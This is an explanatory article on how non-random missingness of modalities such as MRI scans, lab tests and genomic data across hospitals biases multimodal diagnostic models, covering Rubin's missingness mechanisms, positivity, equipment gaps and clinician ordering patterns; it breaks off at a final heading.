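# Non-random missingness of data modalities across clinical sites and how it biases multimodal diagnostic models

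## What it means for a modality to be missing, and when its absence is not random

A multimodal diagnostic model estimates whether a patient has a disease by combining several kinds of data, called modalities, such as brain scans, blood results, doctors' notes and voice recordings. Developers train the model on past patients whose diagnoses are known, often from several hospitals, and many of those patients lack one or more modalities. *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025) describes this absence as rarely random and links it to clinical context and to how hospitals allocate resources.

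A 72-year-old woman with a failing memory might go to Hospital A, which has an MRI scanner, and leave with clinic notes, a blood panel and a scan that shows shrinkage in the parts of the brain that support memory. At Hospital B, which has no scanner, she would have only the notes and blood panel. Her brain is the same in both cases, but the model works from three modalities at one hospital and two at the other, so it may well estimate a different risk at each. If the people who live near Hospital B are older or poorer than those who live near Hospital A, any accuracy the model loses without a scan affects those older or poorer patients.

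A missing modality differs from a missing value in how much information remains. If a laboratory loses a patient's sodium result, the rest of the panel still narrows down what it was, but if the whole scan is absent, nothing of the same kind remains in the record. Statisticians developed most of their methods for individual missing values. In *Learning from data with structured missingness*, Mitra, McGough and colleagues (2023) trace the larger gaps to linkage. When researchers join clinical, genomic and imaging datasets, each patient has data from only some of the sources, so the data are missing in blocks. This pattern does not prove that the absence is non-random. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) defines cases in which the gaps depend on one another and on nothing else about the patient, as when a lost referral means that someone gets neither an MRI nor a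 CT scan.

### Why a network needs an input where the patient has none

Most multimodal models use an encoder to turn each modality into a list of numbers, then combine the lists in a step called fusion. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, researchers built all three common forms of fusion. For early fusion, they averaged each patient's repeated measurements, joined the averages to fixed facts in one row, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. They had to leave out the clinical text because it would not fit into a table. For intermediate fusion, they trained a classifier on each modality, removed its output layer to leave an encoder, and fed the joined encoder outputs to a further layer. For late fusion, they kept a complete classifier for each modality and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to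 the classifiers that had done better in validation.

Intermediate fusion is the most common approach in medical work. *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) reports it in 39 of 69 studies. Only 15 of the 69 addressed missing modalities, although the review included only studies that tackled some difficulty of multimodal modelling.

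A missing modality is partly an arithmetic problem. Suppose three encoders each produce four numbers, and the fusion layer multiplies each of the twelve numbers by a weight and adds the results. If a patient at Hospital B lacks one modality, four positions are empty, and someone has to fill them before the sum can be computed. According to *PRIME* (2026), a paper on cancer prognosis, developers typically use zeros or the average features of other patients.

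Replacing a missing feature with zero can shift a patient's score for reasons unrelated to disease. Suppose the score is twice the scan feature plus the blood feature, and the scan feature averages 0.5 among patients who have scans. A patient without a scan then scores one point lower than an average scanned patient with the same blood results. Using the average instead of zero avoids that shift, but it gives every patient without a scan the same scan value, whether well or ill. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, also start with zeros, but they give the network indicators of what is missing so that it can mask those inputs. Late fusion handles missing modalities more easily, since the developer can give the missing modality's classifier a weight of zero; *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise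 missing values* (2026) describes lung cancer models that do this. However, late fusion cannot learn how a finding in one modality changes the meaning of a finding in another.

### The observation pattern and Rubin's three mechanisms

The observation pattern M records which modalities a patient has, with 1 for present and 0 for missing. With the modalities in the order notes, blood panel, MRI, the woman's M is (1, 1, 1) at Hospital A and (1, 1, 0) at Hospital B. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) uses the same coding. Some papers reverse it, including *ICYM2I* by Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), so readers should check which coding a paper uses.

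In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and the standard taxonomy of reasons for missing data grew out of his answer. It classifies those reasons by what the probability of a pattern of missingness depends on. Below, "recorded" means everything on file about the patient, and "unrecorded" means everything else, including what the absent scan would have shown.

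Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when

P(M | recorded, unrecorded) = P(M).

If the scanner at Hospital A breaks down for a week, everyone with an appointment that week will be missing a scan. As long as those patients are similar to patients in other weeks, the absence of their scans is unrelated to their characteristics.

Data are missing at random (MAR) when

P(M | recorded, unrecorded) = P(M | recorded).

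Mitra and colleagues give the example of a physician who orders a battery of tests according to age. Suppose 80% of patients over 70 get a scan and 30% of younger patients do. Among those over 70, patients with and without shrinkage are equally likely to be scanned, so the scanned patients are a fair sample of their age group. One modality can also explain why another is missing. Doctors perform a breast biopsy only after an abnormal mammogram, as Choi and colleagues note, and the mammogram is on file.

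Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when neither simplification holds. In the second half of the example, the physician orders scans based on an unrecorded suspicion of disease. Among patients over 70, perhaps 90% of those with shrinkage and 60% of those without it now get a scan. Age no longer accounts for the difference, and the scanned patients are sicker on average than their age group as a whole.

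The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers at first, because absence under MAR can depend strongly on recorded variables such as age or hospital. Here, non-random missingness includes both MAR and MNAR. Specialists have also used the term inconsistently, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) criticizes unclear usage in the statistical literature. One ambiguity that matters especially for diagnostic models is whether the diagnosis counts as a recorded variable. It is recorded in the training data, so absence that depends only on the diagnosis is MAR there. When the model is used on a new patient, the diagnosis still has to be estimated, so the same absence depends on something unrecorded.

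Rubin's result also covers fewer analyses than is often assumed. Under MAR, an analyst can ignore the cause of absence if the analysis is likelihood-based or Bayesian and the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those of the data. A neural network that receives zeros in place of missing scans is not such an analysis, so MAR alone does not justify ignoring why the scans are missing.

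### A causal graph for site, patient group and health

Verbal definitions make it hard to judge which missingness mechanism operates in a given hospital. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, recommend drawing a diagram instead, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

For the two hospitals, the drawing has six points. Patient group (age, income, place of residence) has an arrow to site, because where people live largely determines which hospital they attend, and another to health state. Health state is the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly. It has arrows to the contents of every modality and to the diagnosis. Site has an arrow to M, since a hospital without a scanner produces no scans. Health state also has an arrow to M, because clinicians order tests when a patient looks ill.

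Mohan and Pearl's rules identify the missingness mechanism from the arrows in the graph. If no arrow enters M, the data are MCAR. If arrows enter M only from variables recorded for every patient, and no unobserved variable causes both M and the rest of the data, they are MAR. Otherwise, they are MNAR. Without the clinician's arrow, M depends only on site, so the data are MAR as long as the dataset includes site. Including the arrow makes them MNAR unless the dataset also records the aspects of the patient's health that influenced the clinician.

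Liang and colleagues draw a similar graph for MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records, and add an arrow from M to the outcome because tests tend to lead to treatment. In their cohort, 20.7% of patients with all four modalities returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with MCAR, but it does not establish MNAR. Sicker patients may have had more tests, the care that followed the tests may have affected readmission, and recorded severity might explain much of either effect.

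### Absence that site explains, and the patients it leaves without a counterpart

Suppose that each hospital sees 1,000 patients with memory complaints, of whom 200 have shrinkage at Hospital A and 400 at Hospital B. Hospital A scans everyone and Hospital B scans no one. If the dataset includes site, absence is MAR, because within each hospital the chance of a scan is the same whatever the scan would show. If a data custodian deletes the site column, 400 of the 600 patients with shrinkage lack a scan (67%), compared with 600 of the 1,400 without shrinkage (43%). Although neither hospital has changed whom it scans, absence in the dataset now depends on the unseen result, and the data are MNAR unless other recorded facts explain the difference.

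Recording the site does not solve everything, however. Corrections for missing data also need positivity, the condition that every type of patient has some chance of having the modality on file:

P(MRI present | recorded) > 0.

At Hospital B this probability is zero because the site never records MRI, which makes the modality structurally absent. Zhang and Daniels (2026), analyzing a weight-loss trial in *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections*, note that when a subpopulation is wholly unobserved, the full distribution is unidentifiable even under MAR, because there are no observed counterparts with which to fill the gaps. The pooled data cannot show that 400 patients at Hospital B have shrinkage, rather than 200 or 600.

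Another term for this is "systematically missing". *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, quotes a study protocol that applies the term to a predictor that a study recorded for none of its participants. *Combining multiple imputation and meta-analysis with individual participant data* contrasts this with sporadic gaps and gives the cost of measurement as a typical cause of systematic missingness. Authors who propose corrections do not always discuss the difference at length. *What Is a Good Imputation Under MAR Missingness?* (2024) constructs a case in which a form of MAR holds but positivity fails, and notes that analyses of imputation often seem to omit discussion of positivity.

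An analyst could restore positivity by leaving site out and matching patients across hospitals on age, notes and blood results, because Hospital A then supplies scans for each type of patient. But MAR, which held automatically when site was included, now requires that matched patients at the two hospitals would have had the same range of scans. That may well be false if people reach Hospital B later in their illness. Unlike the lack of positivity, which is visible in the data, this assumption cannot be checked, because the pooled data contain no scans from Hospital B. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (Wu, Liang and Shi, 2026) includes site and requires a positive chance of observation, so its guarantee does not cover structural absence.

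Near-violations of positivity also cause problems. A hospital that sends two in every hundred patients elsewhere for an MRI technically satisfies positivity, but those two scans must represent all hundred patients.

### Why the data alone cannot separate MAR from MNAR

Suppose 60 of 100 patients over 70 at a single hospital have a scan, and 30 of the scans show shrinkage. If the doctors chose whom to scan without regard to shrinkage, the data are MAR, about 20 of the other 40 patients also have shrinkage, and the true rate is about 50%. If the doctors spotted most of the affected patients and scanned them, the data are MNAR, perhaps only 4 of the other 40 have shrinkage, and the true rate is 34%. The file is the same in both cases, with 30 scans that show shrinkage, 30 that don't, and 40 missing.

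Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for every missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model, there is a missing-at-random (MAR) model that fits the recorded data equally well, however large the sample. Any model of incomplete data splits into three factors: how often each pattern of missingness occurs, how the recorded data are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing data are distributed given the recorded data and the pattern. Only the first two can be estimated from the recorded data. The proof keeps these two from the MNAR model and replaces the third with its MAR version, which changes the predictions for the missing values but not the fit. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) restates the result in general form, showing that a MAR representation exists for every distribution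 of observed data.

Mohan and Pearl give tests for MAR, but they define it more strictly than Rubin does. They let absence depend only on things recorded for everyone, and data can contradict that condition. Suppose that age and site are recorded for everyone, but some patients lack an MRI and others lack a voice recording. Among patients of the same age and site who have an MRI, the MRI result should be unrelated to whether a voice recording exists. If it is related, this stricter form of MAR fails. Passing the test doesn't verify MAR, and the test can't be run when only one variable is incomplete. Better evidence comes from outside the dataset, from people who know whether the hospital owns a scanner, who may order a scan, and on what grounds.

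### What uneven performance means

A missing modality can affect the three relevant measures of accuracy differently. Suppose Hospital A has five patients, three of whom have the disease. The model assigns risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the patients with the disease, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the two healthy patients.

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83; guessing would give 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. If it flags everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, it catches two of the three, or 67%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual disease rates. The average predicted risk of 0.58 is close to the actual rate of 0.60. With more patients, an analyst would check whether about 40 of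 200 people with predicted risks near 20% have the disease.

Five identical patients at Hospital B have no scan, and the zero entered in its place lowers each score by 0.25. Their order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.83, so an audit that compared the two hospitals by AUROC alone would find nothing wrong. But sensitivity drops to one in three, because only the patient at 0.65 remains above the threshold, and the average predicted risk is 0.33 against a true rate of 0.60.

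| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| Average predicted risk (true rate 0.60) | 0.58 | 0.33 |

In practice, a missing scan usually also changes how the model ranks patients by risk. Uneven AUROC means that the model separates ill patients from healthy ones less reliably in one group. Uneven sensitivity means that it misses a larger share of the ill patients in one group, and uneven calibration means that a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to different true risks in different groups. Developers can't prevent all of these differences. A model without a useful scan has less information, so its AUROC at Hospital B will probably be lower however well it is trained. Poor calibration is harder to justify, because a model can be well calibrated even with limited information.

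Averages hide differences between sites. If a model catches 90% of 900 ill patients at a large hospital and 50% of 100 at a small one, its overall sensitivity is 86%. For this reason, Wu and colleagues train their model to give extra weight to the sites where its errors are largest. This improved results at the worst-performing site when sites differed, but they tested it on simulated data and recordings of physical activity, not hospital diagnoses.

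## How equipment, cost and laboratory capacity determine what a site can record

The simplest reason a modality is missing is that the hospital has no machine to record it. *Assessing Surgical Capacity in Guam* (2026) describes two hospitals that both have CT scanners, but only one can perform MRI. If researchers pooled the two hospitals' records, the MRI column would be empty for every patient at the hospital without MRI, except those who brought a scan from elsewhere.

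### From a missing machine to an empty column

A scan reaches a dataset only if the hospital has a working scanner and people to operate it and read the images. The patient also has to get there and pay, and the result has to end up in the file that researchers later copy. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening medical imaging capacity* (2025), a resolution by the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), lists infrastructure, training and operating costs as obstacles, along with the technology itself.

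*CEST MRI* (2026), a review of a spinal imaging technique, puts the price of a standard 1.5-tesla scanner at over $1 million. Low-field scanners, which have much weaker magnets and produce noisier images, cost between $80,000 and $600,000. Maintenance is an additional cost. According to *Repeatable tract-based diffusion metrics on a portable 64 mT MRI* (2026), many scanners in poorer countries stop working once the service contract that came with the purchase runs out.

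Staff can be scarcer than machines. Chetcuti and Chilungulo (2025), in *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings*, report roughly one radiologist for every 7 million people in Malawi, compared with one for every 14,471 in the United Kingdom. In The Gambia and Zimbabwe, *Challenges to fracture service availability and readiness* (2025) found only 10 facilities with both working radiology equipment and staff qualified to use it. Radiologists can read scans remotely, but only if the site has a scanner to produce them. In 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution supporting remote reading, according to the International Society of Radiology's *From Global Commitments to Local Impact*.

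The lack of a specialist can also change which modality a patient's record contains. *Rural Emergency 360°* (2026) reports a rural Québec physician's account that staff use CT for suspected appendicitis when no radiologist is on site, although ultrasound should come first. The record then contains a CT scan and no ultrasound because of staffing rather than the patient's condition.

Laboratories have similar gaps. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* (2025) surveyed eight specialized hospitals in the Amhara region of Ethiopia. Four had a blood gas analyzer and only one had a urine analyzer. A dataset that treats "laboratory results" as one modality would show that modality as present at all eight hospitals, even though they can't all run the same tests.

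Some hospitals send patients elsewhere for scans. In *Childhood cancer care in Northern Tanzania* (2026), 28% of facilities had CT on site and another 68% relied on a scanner in the same town. For MRI, the figures were 4% and 68%. The treating hospital's file may therefore lack a scan that a child had across town, although linking the two sites' records could recover it.

### How a site's gap becomes a patient group's gap

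The share of a group without a modality depends on which hospitals its members attend:

P(missing | group) = Σ P(site | group) × P(missing | site, group),

where the sum runs over all sites. The first factor is how often members of the group attend a given site, and the second is how often they go without the modality there.

Suppose Hospital A scans every patient and Hospital B scans none. If 80% of higher-income patients and 30% of lower-income patients attend Hospital A, and the rest attend Hospital B, the scan is missing for 20% of the higher-income group and 70% of the lower-income group, even though neither hospital treats the two groups differently.

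The second factor can also differ between groups, for example when a hospital has a scanner but some patients cannot afford the fee, or when clinicians order tests unequally. More equipment at Hospital B would close gaps caused by the first factor but might not reduce those caused by the second.

### Differences in access between countries

Most international figures count machines. Chetcuti and Chilungulo cite a 2025 count by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of about 126 MRI units in low-income countries and 32,814 in high-income countries. Rates per head make for a fairer comparison, and *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* (2026) gives these averages from the same agency's database:

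| Machines per million people | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.61 | 1.06 |
| Asia | 9.97 | 4.31 |
| Europe | 22.07 | 19.73 |

The IAEA's *Medical imAGIng and Nuclear mEdicine global resources database (IMAGINE)* relies on research and voluntary contributions from over 170 countries and territories, so its accuracy varies with the contributors. The averages also hide large differences within each continent. An older OECD comparison of Asia-Pacific countries lists 57 MRI units per million people in Japan and fewer than one in Bangladesh, Pakistan and several other countries. *Repeatable tract-based diffusion metrics on a portable 64 mT MRI* cites a 2018 survey that found 84 working MRI units for 372 million people in West Africa. Ghana and Nigeria together had 72 of them, and five countries with a combined population of 62 million had none. MRI was structurally absent at every site in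 those five countries, so matching patients across hospitals within each country could not have restored positivity.

The number of scanners in a country is a poor guide to how often hospitals use them. In its 2025 figures, the OECD names Japan, Australia, the United States, Denmark, Greece, Korea and Italy as having large numbers of scanners per head. The five countries that performed the most CT, MRI and PET examinations per head in 2023 were Luxembourg, Korea, Austria, France and Portugal. Only Korea is in both lists, though this may be partly because only 31 OECD countries report examinations. Scanner numbers and use seem to match better for PET, which shows activity in cells. Denmark has the most PET scanners per head in the OECD and, according to the European Commission, performed the most PET scans per head in the EU in 2023.

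A site can own a scanner and use it without its scans ever entering a dataset. *Low field, high impact* (2025) notes that low- and middle-income countries carry over 70% of the world's disease burden but produce only a small percentage of neuroimaging publications, partly because they lack trained staff and data infrastructure. A hospital without a scanner may never join an imaging study. Its patients are then missing from the training data entirely, so they don't appear in a count of missing modalities.

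### Differences in access within a country

Rural hospitals tend to have less equipment. All 26 rural emergency departments in *Rural Emergency 360°* had basic laboratory services around the clock in 2016–17, but 16 had CT and two had MRI. These figures count only on-site services, so some patients will have had an MRI after a transfer. In Germany, where machines are plentiful overall, *Radiology Access in Rural Germany* (2025) reports fewer CT and MRI scanners and longer waits in sparsely populated regions.

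Access to equipment also varies by type of institution. *Implementation of PET/CT in radiation oncology* (2024) surveyed German radiation oncologists about their access to combined PET and CT scanning. At university hospitals, 33 of 40 respondents reported access, compared with 14 of 55 in private practices and outpatient centres, some of whom left the question blank. Academic hospitals supply much of the data for medical research, so a developer who trains a model on their records could easily overestimate how many patients elsewhere will have a PET scan.

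Insurance can make a test unavailable to a patient even when the scanner is nearby. In the German interviews reported in *Barriers and solutions in cross-sector care for metastatic prostate cancer patients* (2025), professionals said PET/CT was generally reimbursed without difficulty for privately insured patients, but for others only through a particular specialist outpatient scheme. The interviews do not measure how many scans this restriction prevents.

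*Geographic variability in contemporary utilization of PET imaging for prostate cancer* (2025) measures scans using claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Patients outside metropolitan areas were less likely to have a PET scan, and living in a rural area reduced the odds more for Black patients. A lack of insurance cannot explain this result, since all the patients had Medicare. Residence alone cannot explain it either, because its effect depended on race. But claims data cannot separate the effect of distance to a scanner from that of a doctor's decision not to order a scan.

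Genomic testing requires a sequencing laboratory and someone to pay for the test. *Personalised neoantigen vaccines for precision oncology in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that some cities in the region have sequencing platforms, while many rural provinces lack even basic immunohistochemistry, which stains tissue to detect particular proteins. In Indonesia, even insured patients often cannot afford comprehensive genomic profiling. The sequencing results that a cancer model needs as input would therefore be available mostly for city residents who can pay.

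### The PIONeeR lung cancer study

*Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values* reports that 39% of the entries are missing from the dataset of PIONeeR, a French study of resistance to immunotherapy. The dataset covers 437 patients with advanced lung cancer from 17 hospitals and has 378 biomarkers from eight sources. Each hospital collected samples and sent them to specialized laboratories, several of them at the university hospital in Marseille.

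| Source | Who produced the data | Missingness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic clinical facts | Each hospital | Under 5% |
| Routine blood tests | Each hospital | Largely available |
| Immune-cell measurements | Marseille | Largely available |
| Blood-vessel markers | Marseille | Absent at the other 16 hospitals |
| PD-L1, a protein that guides treatment | Marseille | 16% |
| Tumour mutations | Marseille and the company Veracyte | 34% |
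| Two detailed tissue-staining assays | Veracyte and Innate Pharma | Up to 70% |

The blood-vessel markers are structurally absent for about 240 patients because the protocol limited vascular monitoring to patients enrolled in Marseille, who made up 45% of the total. The location of the laboratory does not explain the gap, since a Marseille laboratory also measured the immune cells, and those results exist for most patients at all the hospitals. A list of each hospital's equipment would therefore not have predicted which patients lacked the vascular markers.

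Whether a tumour assay could be run depended instead on the amount and quality of the biopsy tissue. Mutation data were missing about twice as often as PD-L1 data, which the researchers attribute to the greater complexity of sequencing.

To see whether these gaps were related to prognosis, the researchers compared how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. They found no significant difference between Marseille and the other hospitals, and concluded that the choice of hospital was unlikely to distort the predictions. That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because a non-significant result in groups of about 200 and 240 patients does not establish that the groups are the same. Even if survival were identical, the blood-vessel markers might still differ between hospitals, and nobody measured them outside Marseille.

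The researchers then compared survival between patients with and without each data source. Survival differed significantly for immune-cell measurements (p = 0.01) and mutations (p = 0.005). Neither difference remained significant when the researchers separated patients receiving their first treatment from those treated before, although the smaller groups also made differences harder to detect. This fits MAR, since line of treatment, which was recorded, may explain the relation between missing data and survival. The researchers did not formally characterize the missingness mechanism.

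### How the stacking method handles the gaps

The researchers use stacking, a form of late fusion. They first train two survival models on each source, using patients who have at least half of that source's values. Each model gives a patient a risk score, and a final model combines the scores. To avoid training the final model on unrealistically accurate scores, the researchers compute each patient's training scores with models that were not trained on that patient's outcome.

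For each of the eight sources, the final model receives two risk scores and the share of that source's values that are missing, which makes 24 numbers per patient. Patients outside Marseille have no vascular scores, so the method fills in the two scores with the averages of other patients. Since a source can contain up to 142 biomarkers, imputing the scores means filling in far fewer values than imputing the original measurements would.

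The researchers judged the predictions by the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by the time until an event. The best stacked model scored 0.690, compared with 0.679 for a single model of the same type trained on all the biomarkers after imputation. The improvement was larger for a linear model (from 0.580 to 0.664), and one type of boosting did not improve. Filling in the raw data before stacking made almost no difference, so the researchers suggest that the number of biomarkers was a bigger obstacle than the missing values.

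The method also ranked first on a public benchmark of 21 cancer datasets when the researchers trained it on patients with missing sources. However, every patient in the benchmark's test sets had complete data. The PIONeeR test sets included patients with missing data, but the reported scores pool all 17 hospitals, and the researchers left a direct evaluation of predictions for these patients to future work. The study therefore does not show whether the model is equally accurate inside and outside Marseille.

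### Why the missing-block indicators added almost nothing

The researchers also tested whether the eight missingness rates, which they call missing-block indicators, helped the final model. Shuffling the indicators among patients had a negligible effect on how well the model predicted.

Logistics probably caused many of the gaps. For example, the indicator for missing blood-vessel markers mainly separates Marseille patients from everyone else, and survival was similar in the two groups. Where absence did correlate with survival, the indicator added little information because the final model already included the line of treatment. Absence can be a much stronger predictor in hospitals where doctors order a test because a patient looks ill.

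The technique may also have understated the indicators' value. The final model adds one input at a time and favours the strongest, so it may hardly use a weaker input that overlaps with a stronger one. The researchers raise this problem for the biomarker sources, and it applies equally to the indicators.

Gaps can still harm predictions when a missingness indicator is useless, because the model has less information about patients who lack a source. A useless indicator suggests only that absence is weakly related to a patient's prognosis. In PIONeeR the harm may have been small, because the three most useful sources were the clinical facts, routine blood tests and PD-L1, which most patients had. If the strongest predictor had been a test available only in Marseille, the same gaps could have made predictions much worse everywhere else.

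### Permanent absence, breakdown, delay and poor quality

A dataset usually records every missing scan with the same zero, but different causes leave different patterns. When a site cannot perform a scan at all (structural absence), that scan is missing for all of its patients in every year. Some patients cannot have a particular scan at any site, for example because an implant makes MRI unsafe. Hou, Moraros and colleagues list contraindications among the causes of missing imaging in *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*.

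When a machine breaks down, the hospital's records lack its data until someone repairs it. Chetcuti and Chilungulo report that staff at their hospital in Malawi often suspect dust and heat when equipment fails. The data from such a period can be missing completely at random (MCAR), but not if the hospital sent its most urgent cases elsewhere in the meantime. If nobody repairs the machine, only earlier patients are available for comparison, and they become less suitable as the hospital's patients and practices change.

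A delayed scan is harder to notice than a missing one because it eventually appears in the file. Suppose a rural patient waits six weeks for an MRI and a developer assembles the training data a year later. The patient's record looks complete, but a doctor using the model at the first appointment would have had no scan. The developer can detect this missingness shift only by comparing the date of each scan with the date the prediction was needed.

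Over 32 months, pediatric teams at the Malawian hospital requested 43 low-field MRI scans, but 12 of the patients never had one. The hospital had no written explanation for any of the missing scans. Chetcuti and Chilungulo suggest that some of the children may have died, since many arrive very late in their illness, and that some families may have left for financial or social reasons or turned to traditional medicine. Without a recorded reason, an analyst cannot tell whether a missing scan reflects the severity of the child's illness or the family's poverty.

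A scan recorded as a one in the observation pattern can still be of poor quality. *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* cites an assessment in which most MRI scanners in Africa were low-field or obsolete, so two hospitals can both report an MRI while giving a model different amounts of detail. Deleting the poor scans creates new gaps, which may depend on the patient's health. A confused patient is more likely to move during a scan and blur it, so a quality check at a memory clinic could remove the scans of the patients it is most important for the model to recognize.

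## How clinicians' decisions make the absence of a test informative

A hospital with a working scanner can still have no scans for most of its patients, because clinicians order scans only for patients they decide need one. That decision depends partly on how ill the patient looks, so a missing test can be evidence about the patient's health.

### From symptom to record

When clinicians order a test only on suspicion, a result reaches the record in four steps. The patient seeks care for a symptom, a clinician suspects a disease, the clinician orders the test, and the result enters the file. The chance of finding it there is the product of the chances at each step:

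P(result on file) = P(seeks care) × P(suspicion | seeks care) × P(order | suspicion) × P(recorded | order).

Small disadvantages at each step multiply. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 of getting through the first three steps, and the other has chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. If every ordered test reaches the file, the first patient has a result 65% of the time and the second 34%.

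Insurance, working hours and distance mostly affect whether a patient seeks care. Bias affects what a clinician suspects, for example when they take one group's pain less seriously. Guidelines, local protocol and time pressure affect whether the clinician orders the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, mention how long a clinician needs to enter an order and whether the laboratory runs the test in the evening or at weekends. A protocol can also remove the clinician's judgement. If every new arrival gets the same blood panel, we can't infer from its presence what anyone suspected.

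### Three ways a group ends up with more gaps

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three scenarios in which patient groups have different patterns of missing data. The causal graphs for these scenarios share five variables: the patient's group, the disease, a measurement that everyone has, a measurement that some patients lack, and an indicator of whether that second measurement is present. Group and disease influence both measurements in every graph. The graphs differ in which variables directly affect the indicator.

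When access to care is limited, a patient's group affects which tests are missing. For example, patients whose insurance does not cover an annual checkup have no checkup results. As with site, the data are MAR if the dataset records the group, but a dataset that records race may omit insurance or distance to the hospital. If those also affect health, the data are MNAR.

When guidelines are fitted to another group, missingness can depend on the value the test would have given, which a causal graph shows as an arrow from the complete measurement to the missingness indicator. Researchers historically studied cardiovascular disease mainly in men, and the symptoms that prompt a test may be less typical of women. Suppose a guideline calls for a heart scan when a patient reports chest pain, and 80% of men with the disease report it but only 50% of women do. Clinicians who follow the guideline for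 everyone will scan 80% of the ill men and 50% of the ill women. If chest pain is recorded, the scans are missing at random (MAR), meaning that missingness depends only on recorded data. However, strict adherence violates positivity, the requirement that every type of patient has some chance of being scanned, because patients without chest pain are never scanned. The dataset would then contain no scans of ill women without chest pain, and reweighting the other scans could not replace them.

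In the scenario that Jeanselme and colleagues call confirmation bias, whether a measurement is missing depends on its value, or on something unrecorded that is correlated with that value. For example, if a doctor orders a blood test only for patients who look unwell, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), and the missing results would be normal more often than the recorded ones. The patient's group still matters, because the same disease may make patients in one group look less ill and therefore less likely to be tested.

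A hospital's data can reflect all three scenarios at once, but the scenarios need different treatment. In simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues, no method of filling in missing data worked best for the smaller group in every scenario.

### Order counts in intensive care

Jeanselme and colleagues also examined MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They selected 36,296 adults who survived at least 24 hours after admission. For each patient, they counted the laboratory orders on the first day and how many of 67 possible tests the patient had.

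| Group | Mean orders | Mean distinct tests |
|---|---|---|
| Died within about a week | 7.57 | 37.22 |
| Survived | 5.68 | 40.80 |
| Black | 5.24 | 40.94 |
| Other ethnicities | 5.86 | 40.52 |
| Female | 5.54 | 40.75 |
| Male | 6.03 | 40.41 |
| Publicly insured | 5.67 | 40.46 |
| Privately insured | 6.11 | 40.75 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but even small differences can be significant in a dataset this large. Black patients had 0.62 fewer orders on average, while the standard deviation within each group was more than four.

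Patients who died had more orders but fewer distinct tests than survivors, so a model that takes the latest value of each test would have three or four more empty inputs for them. Doctors may have repeated a few urgent tests and skipped routine ones, though the counts cannot confirm this. Whether sicker patients have more data here depends on whether one counts orders or distinct tests. In other records, sicker patients do have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients in a category of severe illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones.

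Black, female and publicly insured patients had about as many kinds of test as other patients, but clinicians ordered them less often, so a model would have less up-to-date information about their health. An audit that counted only missing tests would not detect this difference.

Jeanselme and colleagues state that observational data alone cannot distinguish the causes of these patterns. The extra orders for patients who died are consistent with confirmation bias, if doctors monitor sicker patients more closely. The lower counts for the other groups might reflect unequal care, differences in underlying illness, or other medically relevant factors.

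### When the order predicts more than the result

Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated between July 2005 and July 2006, and used 272 laboratory tests to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having the test was associated with survival, whatever its result, after adjustment for age, sex and race.

For 211 of the 233 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who didn't, and for the other 22 they were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. A dataset might therefore code a missing blood gas test and a missing cholesterol test both as zero, even though patients without the blood gas test were more likely to survive and patients without the cholesterol test were more likely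 to die.

The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test) predicted survival. Either the result or the timing improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count taken at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count taken at 4 pm. Doctors rarely test healthy people at 4 am. Many of the patients tested then were already in hospital, which explained some but not all of the difference.

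These models were deliberately simple and each used only one kind of test, so they do not show that test results are unnecessary. For 127 of the 210 tests with a repeat measurement, the best model used both the result and the timing. Agniel and colleagues also warn that a model built on such patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals work differently.

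### How much ordering differs between hospitals

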